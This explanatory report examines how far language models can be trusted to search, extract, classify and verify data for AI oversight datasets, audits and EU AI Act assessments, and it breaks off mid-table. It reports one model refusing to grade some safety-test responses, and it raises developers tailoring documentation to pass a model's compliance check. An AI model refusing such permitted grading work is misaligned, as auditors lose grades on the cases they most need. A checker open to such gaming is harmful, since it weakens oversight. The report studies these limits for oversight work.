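# How far language models can be trusted to check the datasets used for AI oversight

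## What do models check, and how is a checker scored?

An oversight dataset is a structured collection of facts about AI companies, AI systems or AI-related incidents, which regulators, researchers and the public use to hold developers to account. Each entry (a company, a product, an incident) is a record, and each fact or rating in a record is a field. Until recently, people filled in nearly all fields by hand from company documents, news stories and court filings. The work is slow, and few people do it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits 902 new incidents to one editor, Daniel Atherton, and 93 to the next named contributor.

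Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read the same material far faster, and several of these projects now use them. How much to trust the result depends on which part of the work the model did and what its accuracy score measures.

### Three kinds of dataset

Transparency indexes rate companies on what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models such as Gemini or Llama) on 100 yes-or-no indicators each, for a total of 1,300 values. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and 36 cover its use after release. For example, they include whether the company discloses the energy it used for the final training run and whether it discloses a policy to protect whistleblowers.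 Every indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. Each yes earns one point, and the average score was 40.69 out of 100.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input) in 45 fields each. Most of those fields hold a few words of free text rather than a yes or no.

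Incident databases collect cases of harm. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes cases in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian and police arrested an innocent person because of a facial recognition system. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed a little over 750 incidents, and the database now has at least 1,600. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a source document such as a news article or a court filing, from an incident, which is the editors' own short account of the event. Several reports can support one incident. An incident's fields include a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, and whoever was harmed. The editors record public allegations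 without judging whether they are true, so a field can be correct, meaning faithful to its sources, even if the allegation later turns out to be false.

An audit file covers a single system in depth. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out a procedure in which the company under audit submits documents as evidence for each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more documents or interviews where necessary, decides whether the evidence is truthful, and publishes a report. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for approving high-risk uses of AI, lists what a finished file would contain: the version of the policy that applied, a description of the deployment, an inventory of the evidence, test results, scores, the decision, and a cryptographic hash of each component. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the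 file. Outsiders can use it to confirm that a document is the one the auditor saw, but not that the document is accurate.

Real audit files are often incomplete or contain errors. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), a paper on companies' internal audits, warned that documentation may be scattered across teams or not exist. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on financial audits, includes miscoded accounts and documents that contradict one another because real clients' files have the same faults.

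### One field, from document to published value

In an invented example, an index has the indicator "Does the company disclose the energy used in the final training run?" The company, Northlake, has published a 70-page technical report, a sustainability page and a dozen blog posts. One sentence in an appendix, on page 63 of the report, gives 4.1 gigawatt-hours for the final run.

Search is finding that sentence. A model may also return the sustainability page, which looks relevant but doesn't answer the question, because it gives the electricity use of all Northlake's data centres together. Extraction is writing the fact into the field, as "4.1 GWh, final training run, technical report, p. 63". Classification is applying the index's rule to that fact. Northlake has disclosed a figure for the final run, so the value is "yes" and the company gets its point. Verification comes afterwards, when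 a person or a model compares the value in the field with page 63 and judges whether the page supports it.

Under the procedure Wan and colleagues followed, two people would then score the field independently and settle any disagreement by discussion. Northlake would see the result and could object before publication.

These four jobs fail in different ways. If the search stops at the sustainability page, the field may read "not disclosed" and Northlake loses a point it had earned. If the extraction turns 4.1 into 41, Northlake keeps the point, but anyone who uses the number is misled. A classifier that accepts the data-centre total as good enough would give the same point to a company that never published a figure for the final run. A verifier that reads only the cited page could catch the wrong number and perhaps the misapplied rule, but it can't catch the failed search, because "not disclosed"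 has no cited page to check.

Auditors also use "verification" in a stronger sense, to mean deciding whether a company's evidence is true. Here, verification by a language model means only checking that a field matches its source, so an accurate copy of a false statement passes.

Projects use models for different steps in building and checking a dataset. Wan and colleagues received no report from six of the 13 companies. For those six, the team ran a search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 alongside its own search, and people reviewed everything the agent found. Staufer and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 to help produce a list of 95 candidate agents. People chose 30 of them and filled in the fields. GPT-5.2 then searched the web again for each field and wrote its own version, with a confidence rating and a note of any discrepancy. An annotator compared the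 two versions and checked every source by hand.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language-model pipeline only for classification, sorting the 1,600 incidents by risk, cause and severity of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* gives two reasons for automating this step: the number of incidents may grow beyond what people can handle, and a model can re-sort all the old records whenever researchers change the categories.

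### The measures

Scoring a checker requires a reference standard, a set of answers that the testers treat as correct. People usually make it, so it can contain mistakes. Each item then falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is something the checker should have found and did. A false negative (FN) is something it should have found and missed. A false positive (FP) is something it returned or flagged wrongly, and a true negative (TN) is something it rightly left alone.

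| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the items it should find, the share it finds |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Of the items it should leave alone, the share it leaves alone |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Of the items it returns or flags, the share that are right |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | The share of all items it gets right |

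These scores depend on what counts as a "positive", which is a relevant fact in extraction and an error in verification. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*. In autumn 2024 they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet extract facts from ten documents that a human reviewer had already worked through. The model found under 25% of the relevant facts the reviewer had recorded (its recall). They then planted 39 errors in the reviewer's table, such as wrong dates, swapped columns and stray sentences, and told the model to check it against the documents. It detected 2 of the 39, a sensitivity to errors of 5%.

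Both results are poor, but they measure different abilities, and a better model could easily do well on one and badly on the other. The numbers are weak evidence about models in use in December 2026, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old and the team chose not to tune its prompts. Still, a figure like "95% sensitivity" is meaningless without knowing whether the checker was looking for facts or for errors.

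Precision can also mislead. Both extraction methods in that study had precision above 90%, yet in the open-ended fields, the reviewer judged only 34% of one method's excerpts and 45% of the other's to be relevant to the field where the model had put them. Part of the gap arises because the study counted a correct excerpt in the wrong field as a miss rather than a false positive.

Exact agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same value. It can be measured without deciding which rater is right. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 6 abnormal and 11 normal traces and differ on 3, so exact agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%.

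Some of that would happen by luck. One doctor calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of traces. Kappa subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the two human scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 values. The initial scores averaged about 31 out of 100. If both scorers said yes at roughly that rate, they would agree 57% of the time by chance alone, which gives a rough estimate of 0.75 for kappa.

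For ratings on an ordered scale, the score should also reflect how far apart two answers are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative grades the severity of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). If a person answered 5, a model that answers 4 is much closer than one that answers 1, but exact agreement and plain kappa treat both errors the same. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of the gap, so a one-step gap gets a penalty of 1 and a four-step gap gets a penalty of 16.

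### A thousand records, fifty of them wrong

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 records, each with one value to check, and 50 of the values are wrong. A checker catches 80% of the errors (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the correct records (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flags, 40 point to real errors, a precision of 30%. Precision is this low even though the checker is right about 90% of correct records, because correct records outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Wrongly flagging 10% of the correct records produces 95 false flags, more than twice the number of real errors caught. Of the 865 records without a flag, 10 (1.2%) contain errors.

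This checker lets a person read 135 records instead of 1,000, and if that person judges every flagged record correctly, the share of wrong records in the dataset drops from 5% to 1%. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit. The checker gets 895 of the 1,000 records right, or 89.5%, while a checker that never flagged anything would get 95%. Kappa ranks the two more sensibly, at 0.39 for this checker and 0 for the one that flags nothing.

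With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Wrong records per 1,000 | Records flagged | Real errors among them | Precision | Errors left among unflagged records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |
| 50 | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |
| 10 | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 of 893 (0.2%) |

Doctors know this problem from screening for rare diseases. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while precision (which doctors call positive predictive value) rises and falls with how common the disease is. Sensitivity and specificity are probably less stable for oversight data. If editors have already fixed the obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will tend to be subtle, so a model's sensitivity may fall as errors get rarer.

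When errors are rare, improving specificity raises precision more than improving sensitivity does. If the checker in the example cleared 98% of correct records instead of 90%, false alarms would drop from 95 to 19 and precision would rise to 68%, even if it caught no more errors. Perfect sensitivity at the old specificity would raise precision to only 34%.

The meaning of a published error rate depends on whether it is measured per field or per record. With 45 fields per record, as in the AI Agent Index, an error rate of 1% per field would leave about 36% of records with at least one error, if errors were independent.

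### Why systematic reviews are the closest comparison

Few people have measured how well models do these jobs on oversight data. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, for example, relies on spot-checks and has not yet finished systematically validating its classifier. There is much more evidence on how well models do them in systematic reviews, in which researchers, mostly in medicine, gather all the work on a question under a protocol they fix in advance.

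Systematic reviewers do much the same work as people who build datasets for AI oversight. They search large databases, screen the results for relevance, extract the same defined facts from every remaining study, and check one another's entries. *Large language models streamline automated systematic review* (2025) tested models separately on screening and extraction. For extraction, each model had to supply 1,120 data points on study details, treatments and outcomes from 20 randomised trials. That is 56 per trial, not far from the AI Agent Index's 45 per agent. The AI Incident Database uses similar double-checking. According to its *CSETv0* page, two annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, classify each incident independently, and peer review and random quality checks follow.

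The comparison is weaker in other ways too. Reports of medical trials follow a standard layout, so readers know roughly where to find the number of patients. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues had to search websites, code repositories, model cards (short technical descriptions of a model), research papers and regulatory filings, some of them in Chinese. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that incident reports vary in quality and detail.

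Stewart-Evans and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ten documents, a mix of academic papers and policy literature. Its accuracy on authors, dates and titles was 83% with one method and 100% with the other, but on open-ended fields, such as the strengths of a policy, it was between 10% and 16%. Because the easy and hard fields came from the same documents, the drop is better evidence that loosely defined fields cause errors than that messy sources do, though both are common in oversight datasets.

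They also contain many entries that report an absence. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature does not exist. Of their 1,350 fields, 227 had no information to report. About 59% of the values in the Foundation Model Transparency Index are zeros, which means the scorers saw no disclosure or an insufficient one. Checking such a value often requires repeating the search.

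The people who write the sources also have an interest in the result. Medical researchers and the drug companies that pay for trials do too, but they seldom write a paper in answer to the reviewer's own checklist. Seven of the companies in the Foundation Model Transparency Index did so, with a report that addressed each of the 100 indicators. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. Much of that may be real improvement, since the index is partly meant to draw out new disclosures. But a company has every reason to point out a mistake that lowered its score and little reason to mention one that raised it, so this kind of review will mostly correct scores that were too low.

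Relying less on companies for information requires more searching. According to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. For incidents, Atherton and McGregor tell editors that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did but self-protective about who was responsible. They say the strongest records usually pair these documents with independent journalism.

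## How well do models gather evidence for transparency indexes and audits?

Wan and colleagues compared their search agent's findings with their own for the six companies that sent no report to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. This comparison is probably the best direct evidence of how well a model gathers evidence for an oversight dataset, but it leaves out some of the numbers readers would most want.

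### An agent against the index team

The six companies were Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The agent ran on Claude 4, which Anthropic, one of the six, released in May 2025. For each of the 100 indicators, the agent received the index's definition, notes and example. It also received a list of web domains the company controls, such as its own site and its pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, which host code and models.

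The agent could run up to ten searches per indicator, using early results to refine later queries. It could extract the full text of PDFs, such as technical reports, instead of relying on search snippets. It returned a score of 0 or 1, a confidence between 0 and 1, the evidence with links, a list of missing information and a written justification. Its instructions allowed a score of 1 only if the company clearly satisfied every criterion. The human searchers also kept to official sources, because press reports may be biased or unconfirmed.

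Members of the team then reviewed the agent's findings. For each indicator, they recorded whether the agent and the people had found much the same information or whether one had found more. The table gives the averages per company, also shown as shares of the indicators in that part of the index.

| Part of the index | Indicators | People found more | Agent found more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream (training data, computing power and other inputs) | 34 | 2.83 (8%) | 0.50 (1%) |
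| Model (properties, risks and release) | 30 | 2.50 (8%) | 3.83 (13%) |
| Downstream (use, policies and monitoring) | 36 | 2.67 (7%) | 8.67 (24%) |
| All | 100 | 8.00 | 13.00 |

The agent missed information on 4 to 16 indicators per company and added information on 8 to 17. For five of the six companies, it added information on more indicators than it missed. For Alibaba, both counts were 16.

Wan and colleagues attribute the split to the kind of reading each part requires. Upstream facts tend to sit in a few documents, such as model cards, that someone has to read closely. Downstream facts are shallower and scattered across many pages, and companies put them under many different headings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, counted 947 different section names in the documentation for five leading models and in 100 model cards from Hugging Face. Usage information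 alone appeared under 97 of them. A person who searches for the expected heading will miss a lot of this information, and few people will check all the others.

In the table, the agent fell behind on 7% or 8% of indicators in every part of the index, while the people fell behind on 1% of upstream indicators and 24% of downstream ones. The difference between upstream and downstream results may therefore have more to do with where people stop searching than with how well the agent reads.

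Companies disclose very little upstream information. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, and Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, so an average of 2.83 misses is a much larger share of what there was to find than the 8% suggests. Alibaba and DeepSeek account for 12 of the 17 upstream misses, and some of their documents were not in English. Language could explain part of the agent's trouble, but the published counts can't separate its effect from that of the depth of reading.

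On the remaining 79 indicators per company, the agent and the people found about the same. This agreement is weaker than it sounds because it includes every indicator on which neither found anything. There must have been many of those, since xAI and Midjourney each ended up with only 14 points out of 100. The agent's recall can't be calculated from these figures either, because that would require knowing how many indicators had relevant information to find, including any that both searches missed.

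Wan and colleagues also don't give a false-positive rate, so the agent's precision is unknown. The human team's mistakes were mainly omissions, but the agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant. Its answers were much wordier than the team's, which left more room for such errors. Wan and colleagues say that telling whether a finding counted often took deep knowledge of the subject. The average of 13 indicators excludes the false leads, which experts had already removed.

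Whether the method is worth copying in another project depends largely on how many false leads the agent returns for each good one. The human search took weeks of work, so an agent that returns two false leads for every good one is well worth using, but at 20 to one, the experts might as well do the searching themselves.

The test also compared information, not scores, so it doesn't show how well the agent judges what satisfies an indicator. An agent could be excellent at searching and still judge this poorly. The agent produced a 0 or 1 for all 600 combinations of company and indicator, but Wan and colleagues don't compare those with the final scores. They merged the relevant parts of the agent's evidence, list of missing information and justification with their own findings, then scored everything by hand. No AI system set or proposed a published score. Finding more information often wouldn't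 change a score anyway, since another blog post about a policy the company has already documented adds no points.

The comparison doesn't seem to have been blind either. The people who judged which side had found more belonged to the team that had done the human search, and they knew which output came from the agent. This could have biased the result in either direction. Wan and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human teams rather than replace them, which fits the evidence for a 2025 model. Newer models very likely search better, but it is harder to guess whether they return fewer false leads.

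### GPT-5.2 as a second reader

The 2025 AI Agent Index used models at the start and end of its work, and people did the part in between. Staufer and colleagues published their prompts, so readers can see what the models could have caught.

The researchers used informal prompts to find candidates. In one, they asked all three chatbots for "the most significant AI agents currently available". In another, they gave ChatGPT the list so far and asked whether any important agents were missing. None of the prompts included the index's numerical thresholds, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion, so it would be unfair to treat the final count, 30 products out of 95 candidates, as a precision of 32%.

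Omissions are the greater danger at this stage, because a product that no model mentions never gets a record. Staufer and colleagues compared their list with the previous year's index, an academic leaderboard and a public directory of more than 600 agents, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI. They don't report how many candidates these checks added, which would have given at least a rough idea of how many the models had missed.

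A model also had a less obvious influence on which products were included. A product could qualify by attracting at least 10,000 web searches, and GPT-5.2 suggested the search terms used to estimate that number. The prompt included a warning about ambiguous names (the browser Comet shares its name with the astronomical object), but poorly chosen terms could still make a product look more or less popular than it was.

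Seven experts then filled in the 1,350 fields, and a second annotator reviewed each entry. They found 37 discrepancies and settled them by discussion. Finally, GPT-5.2 checked the entries in two calls. In the first, it searched for primary sources and wrote a short research summary with links. In the second, it turned the summary into a list of findings, each with its source, and gave a reason for its confidence rating.

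Both prompts included the experts' existing entry, so GPT-5.2 was not an independent second annotator and could simply search for evidence to support that entry. This probably makes it less likely to catch an error than a model given an empty field, although having the entry may help it spot a direct contradiction in a source. Nobody has tested which effect is larger on this kind of data.

Staufer and colleagues don't say how many of GPT-5.2's suggestions they accepted, although an annotator looked at every one. A tally of accepted and rejected changes would have given the model's precision in finding errors, and a breakdown by confidence rating would have shown whether other projects could safely skip the low-confidence suggestions or the high-confidence confirmations. The output format had no field for "agree" or "disagree", so the tally would have had to come from the annotators' notes.

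Without it, the AI Agent Index is good evidence that a small team can add a model to its checks without letting the model decide anything, but not that the model's checks were accurate. Because people rechecked everything, the model can't have saved much labour at that stage.

### Letting models set the scores

In late 2025, Mamirov and colleagues built a pipeline in which models also do the scoring. It searches for public documentation on a model and passes the results to three language models, each of which labels every item in the framework as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The pipeline uses the majority label. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The Foundation Model Transparency Index took a year to cover 13 companies, although that included designing new indicators and long exchanges with the companies.

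Mamirov and colleagues' pipeline put xAI and Anthropic at about 80% compliance. In Wan and colleagues' Foundation Model Transparency Index, xAI scored 14 out of 100, and Anthropic was in a middle group that averaged 36. Both results could be right, because the two studies weight topics differently. The pipeline gives 45% of the weight to safety evaluations and critical risks, which large developers write about at length, while the index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to inputs such as training data, which they mostly keep secret. The two studies may also have looked at different versions of the companies' models.

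But lenient labelling would produce a gap in the same direction, and the obvious way to rule it out is to have people label a sample of the same items. Mamirov and colleagues describe validating the pipeline by running it on many kinds of model, which tests whether it works across formats, not whether its labels are correct. A majority vote reduces random errors, but it doesn't help if all three models label vague sentences too leniently.

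*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) compared a language model with human raters at scoring how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched in each category. The human raters mostly gave similar scores, but the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points on a 5-point scale. The paper attributes this to a lack of worked examples and detailed scoring rules in the prompt, and recommends using the system only to draft material for human review. Transparency indicators usually come with such rules, so a model might do considerably better on them.

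### What an auditor needs that an index doesn't

A transparency index records what the public can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits based on non-public information: the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. The auditor would use this material to verify the company's safety and security claims, and to judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

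The index required only that Northlake, the invented company from the previous section, publish a figure for its energy use. An auditor would check whether the figure is true by asking for electricity bills or data centre logs. If a rule capped energy use, the auditor would also have to decide whether Northlake had complied. Northlake would supply most of the evidence for both decisions, and a better search can't find evidence that the company has chosen to withhold.

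Brundage and colleagues rank audits partly by how much auditors must rely on what the company tells them. At the lowest of their four assurance levels, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, auditors see more non-public material and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth, they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible. They want every frontier developer to reach the first level and the most advanced ones to reach the second soon.

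Using a language model to read the company's file faster or more carefully doesn't move an audit up this scale, because the model depends on the file as much as a human reader does. It could help indirectly, by pointing out contradictions or freeing the auditor's time for interviews. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. That would require a lot of trust in the model, because the auditor would have to rely on the summary without seeing the source.

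Confidentiality can also limit the choice of model. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the French bank BNP Paribas uses to review language models before deployment. The bank doesn't allow prompts or outputs to pass through a third party, so the tool has to run on the bank's own machines. An auditor under a similar rule couldn't send a company's documents to an outside provider's model, however accurate it was.

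Evidence also has to be traceable to the test that produced it. At BNP Paribas, staff wrote the documentation after running the tests, so if engineers then repeated or updated a run, the filed document could describe a different run from the current one. In one review, someone asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, and answering required searching a 209-line log for ten responses. A model checking the old paperwork could have confirmed that the recorded score was 0.50, but not that this was still the current result. The bank's new tool exports every result with the identity of the run it came from.

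Even correct documentation goes out of date. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, give the example of an advisory chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after its assessment, the company updates the collection, and the share of answers containing made-up information rises from 4% to 9%. Because the model hasn't changed, nothing triggers a new assessment, and the assessment file still lists 4%. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

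The EU AI Act already requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to prepare technical documentation before putting them on the market. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Many of these requirements are open to interpretation. For example, the Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy without giving a number. An assessor therefore has to decide what level is appropriate, which is a different task from finding and copying a fact.

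### AIReg-Bench

By some estimates, assessing a system under the AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost up to €7,500, which is an obvious reason to try language models. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, October 2025) was the first open test of how well language models make these assessments. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation, each about a fictional high-risk system and a single article of the Act.

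A language model, gpt-4.1-mini, wrote all 120 excerpts. It first invented systems for eight uses, including exam proctoring, gas delivery and emergency dispatch. For each system and each of five articles, it then wrote instructions on whether and how the system should violate the article. Finally, it wrote an excerpt that followed those instructions. Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

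Six people with legal training did the labelling, three to an excerpt. They rated the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651. This measure resembles kappa but works for more than two raters. In the worst case, a credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s for the same article. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and Marino and colleagues compared each model with the median of the three experts. Five of the ten are enough to show the range:

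| Model | Quadratic weighted kappa | Average error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The models had only the excerpt, the system description and the text of the article, while the experts could consult other sources.

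The model's 0.863 and the experts' alpha of 0.651 are different statistics, so comparing them doesn't show that the model has better legal judgment. The model was compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's ratings. An eccentric expert's ratings have little effect on that median, but they count fully in alpha. Two of the six experts had strong and opposite biases, and leaving them out would have raised alpha to 0.786.

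The bias column probably matters more for oversight, because a checker that is too generous lets violations through. A positive number means the model was more generous than the experts. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on fewer than 2%. GPT-4o was also too generous, and telling it to be harsh and critical reduced its bias but worsened its results on the other three measures. On average, five of the ten models were too generous and five were too strict, so anyone using a model should measure its bias first.

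The larger doubt is whether the test documents resemble real ones. To make them realistic, Marino and colleagues interviewed compliance professionals and reworked their prompts after early versions produced violations that were far too obvious. The experts gave the finished excerpts a median of 4 out of 5 for plausibility. But a model wrote every violation on instruction, in a short passage about the one article in question. A real file might run to hundreds of pages, and the problem might be a missing test that nobody mentions. Its writers would also have a motive to make the system look compliant. Marino and colleagues suggest that developers could learn to write documentation that passes the model's check. AIReg-Bench doesn't test for that, or for whether models are better at judging text that another model wrote.

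They used invented documents because companies hardly ever publish real ones. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (November 2026) shows how scarce real ones are. Its researchers began with 128 public GitHub repositories in the areas that the Act covers, but used only two systems in their evaluation. They had chosen a third, which scored people's risk of welfare fraud, but dropped it because journalists, not the provider, had written its documentation. The study still doesn't fill the gap, because its experts rated the requirements that a tool had drawn up for each system, not a model's verdict on whether the system met them.

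Models can also grade evidence from tests instead of documents. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (September 2026) describes a system that runs safety tests on AI models and uses GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade the responses. Two people also rated a random sample without seeing the other scores, and the two graders agreed with these human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. This is a good result for fairly recent models, but grading test responses is a narrower task than judging legal compliance.

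However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. If a model tends to refuse when the content is dangerous, auditors will lack grades for the responses they most need to check.

### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A model can reach the right verdict without applying the rule it was given. For example, it may recognise that selling medical records without consent is illegal, and would say so whichever law was in the prompt. In October 2026, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues tested for this in *Verdict Without the Rule*, using about 3,900 cases from 20 areas, including data protection, finance and AI safety. They gave models a case and a rule, recorded the verdict, and then deleted the rule, replaced it with one from an unrelated field, or reversed its obligations by changing "must" to "must not".

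When given the correct rule, the four general-purpose models were right in 90% to 92% of cases. Deleting the rule changed only 5% to 8% of verdicts and changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. Two of the models were slightly more accurate without it. Replacing it with an irrelevant rule changed 8% to 12% of verdicts, and reversing it changed 6% to 14%.

The models did use the rule when they needed it. Sadhu and colleagues picked out the cases in which deleting the rule had turned a right answer into a wrong one, between 94 and 187 per general-purpose model. In these cases, swapping the rule changed the verdict at least 73% of the time. But the typical case was easy enough to judge without the rule. A score of 91% therefore doesn't show whether a model used the rule or didn't need it, and an auditor will mostly want help with harder cases.

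There are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. The models were small or old, with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B. The main prompt also cut off every rule after 300 characters, or about 50 words, so the decisive clause may often have been missing. On a set of contract questions, whose answers depend more on exact wording, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict 32% of the time. Asking the models to quote the relevant clause before answering didn't significantly improve any of them and made one worse.

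The method is more useful than the figures because it needs no reference standard, so a project could run it on its own data for very little money. For example, the Foundation Model Transparency Index could give an agent the evidence for each indicator, have it score them with and without the notes that define a sufficient disclosure, and count how many scores change. If few do, the agent is probably scoring on a general impression of openness. Judging by the published results, nobody has done this for an oversight dataset or for AIReg-Bench.

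Paul and Nandy avoid the problem by using ordinary code instead of asking a model for a verdict. They turned the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail checks that run automatically before and after a company deploys its system. Where the Act is vague, someone has to choose a number, give a reason for it and record both with the result. On two business systems, the checks reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit, including three violations serious enough to bring penalties, and cut the labour by about 75%.

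Two systems are a small sample, and the approach requires access to the running system, which outside researchers compiling an index don't have. People must also still make the hardest judgement, which is whether the thresholds are high enough. A check can establish that a chatbot resisted 95% of attacks when the threshold was 90%, but a regulator may think that 90% was too low.

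## How well do models classify AI incidents?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents, and publishes the labels without a person reviewing each one. The 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used its data. In June 2026, the initiative tested whether models can assign these labels as consistently as experts. The results were encouraging, but the test covered only ten incidents, and parts of its design favoured the models.

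### How the MIT tracker works

The tracker starts from the raw reports in the AI Incident Database. Simon Mylius, who developed the tool, described its two steps on the database's blog in April 2025. In the first, a Claude Sonnet model summarises the incident, lists the harms and classifies the risk. It chooses one of seven domains, such as discrimination or malicious use, and one of the narrower subdomains, which now number 24. It labels the cause by whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after deployment. The tool also assigns one of the EU AI Act's four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable.

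In the second step, the model rates the severity of harm in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement. It receives only the structured list of harms from the first step, because Mylius found that commentary in the original reports led to misclassifications. But if the first step leaves out a harm, the second can't rate it. The tool stores a short reason for every decision, so people can trace mistakes.

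Mylius's spot-checks at the time suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Some gaps were much wider, and Mylius traced several of those to sparse or inconsistent reports.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the test, which used ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and labelled the incidents independently, following the same instructions as the model and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

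The team compared eight models with this consensus: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (the tracker's model at the time), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6; OpenAI's GPT-5.2; Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B; and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The team ran each model three times on the same incidents to measure how often it repeated its answers.

Before their discussion, the reviewers agreed only weakly on harm severity (quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31) and moderately on the EU AI Act level (0.56). The team used the reviewers' agreement with each other as the human baseline for the models.

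| Label | Ratings | Models against the human baseline, original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 100 | Several reached it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 beat it most clearly |
| EU AI Act level | 10 | Four of the eight scored below chance |
| Cause | 30 | All eight beat it comfortably |
| Domain | 10 | Most were close to it; Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above |
| Subdomain | 10 | Those that fell short did so by about one incident |

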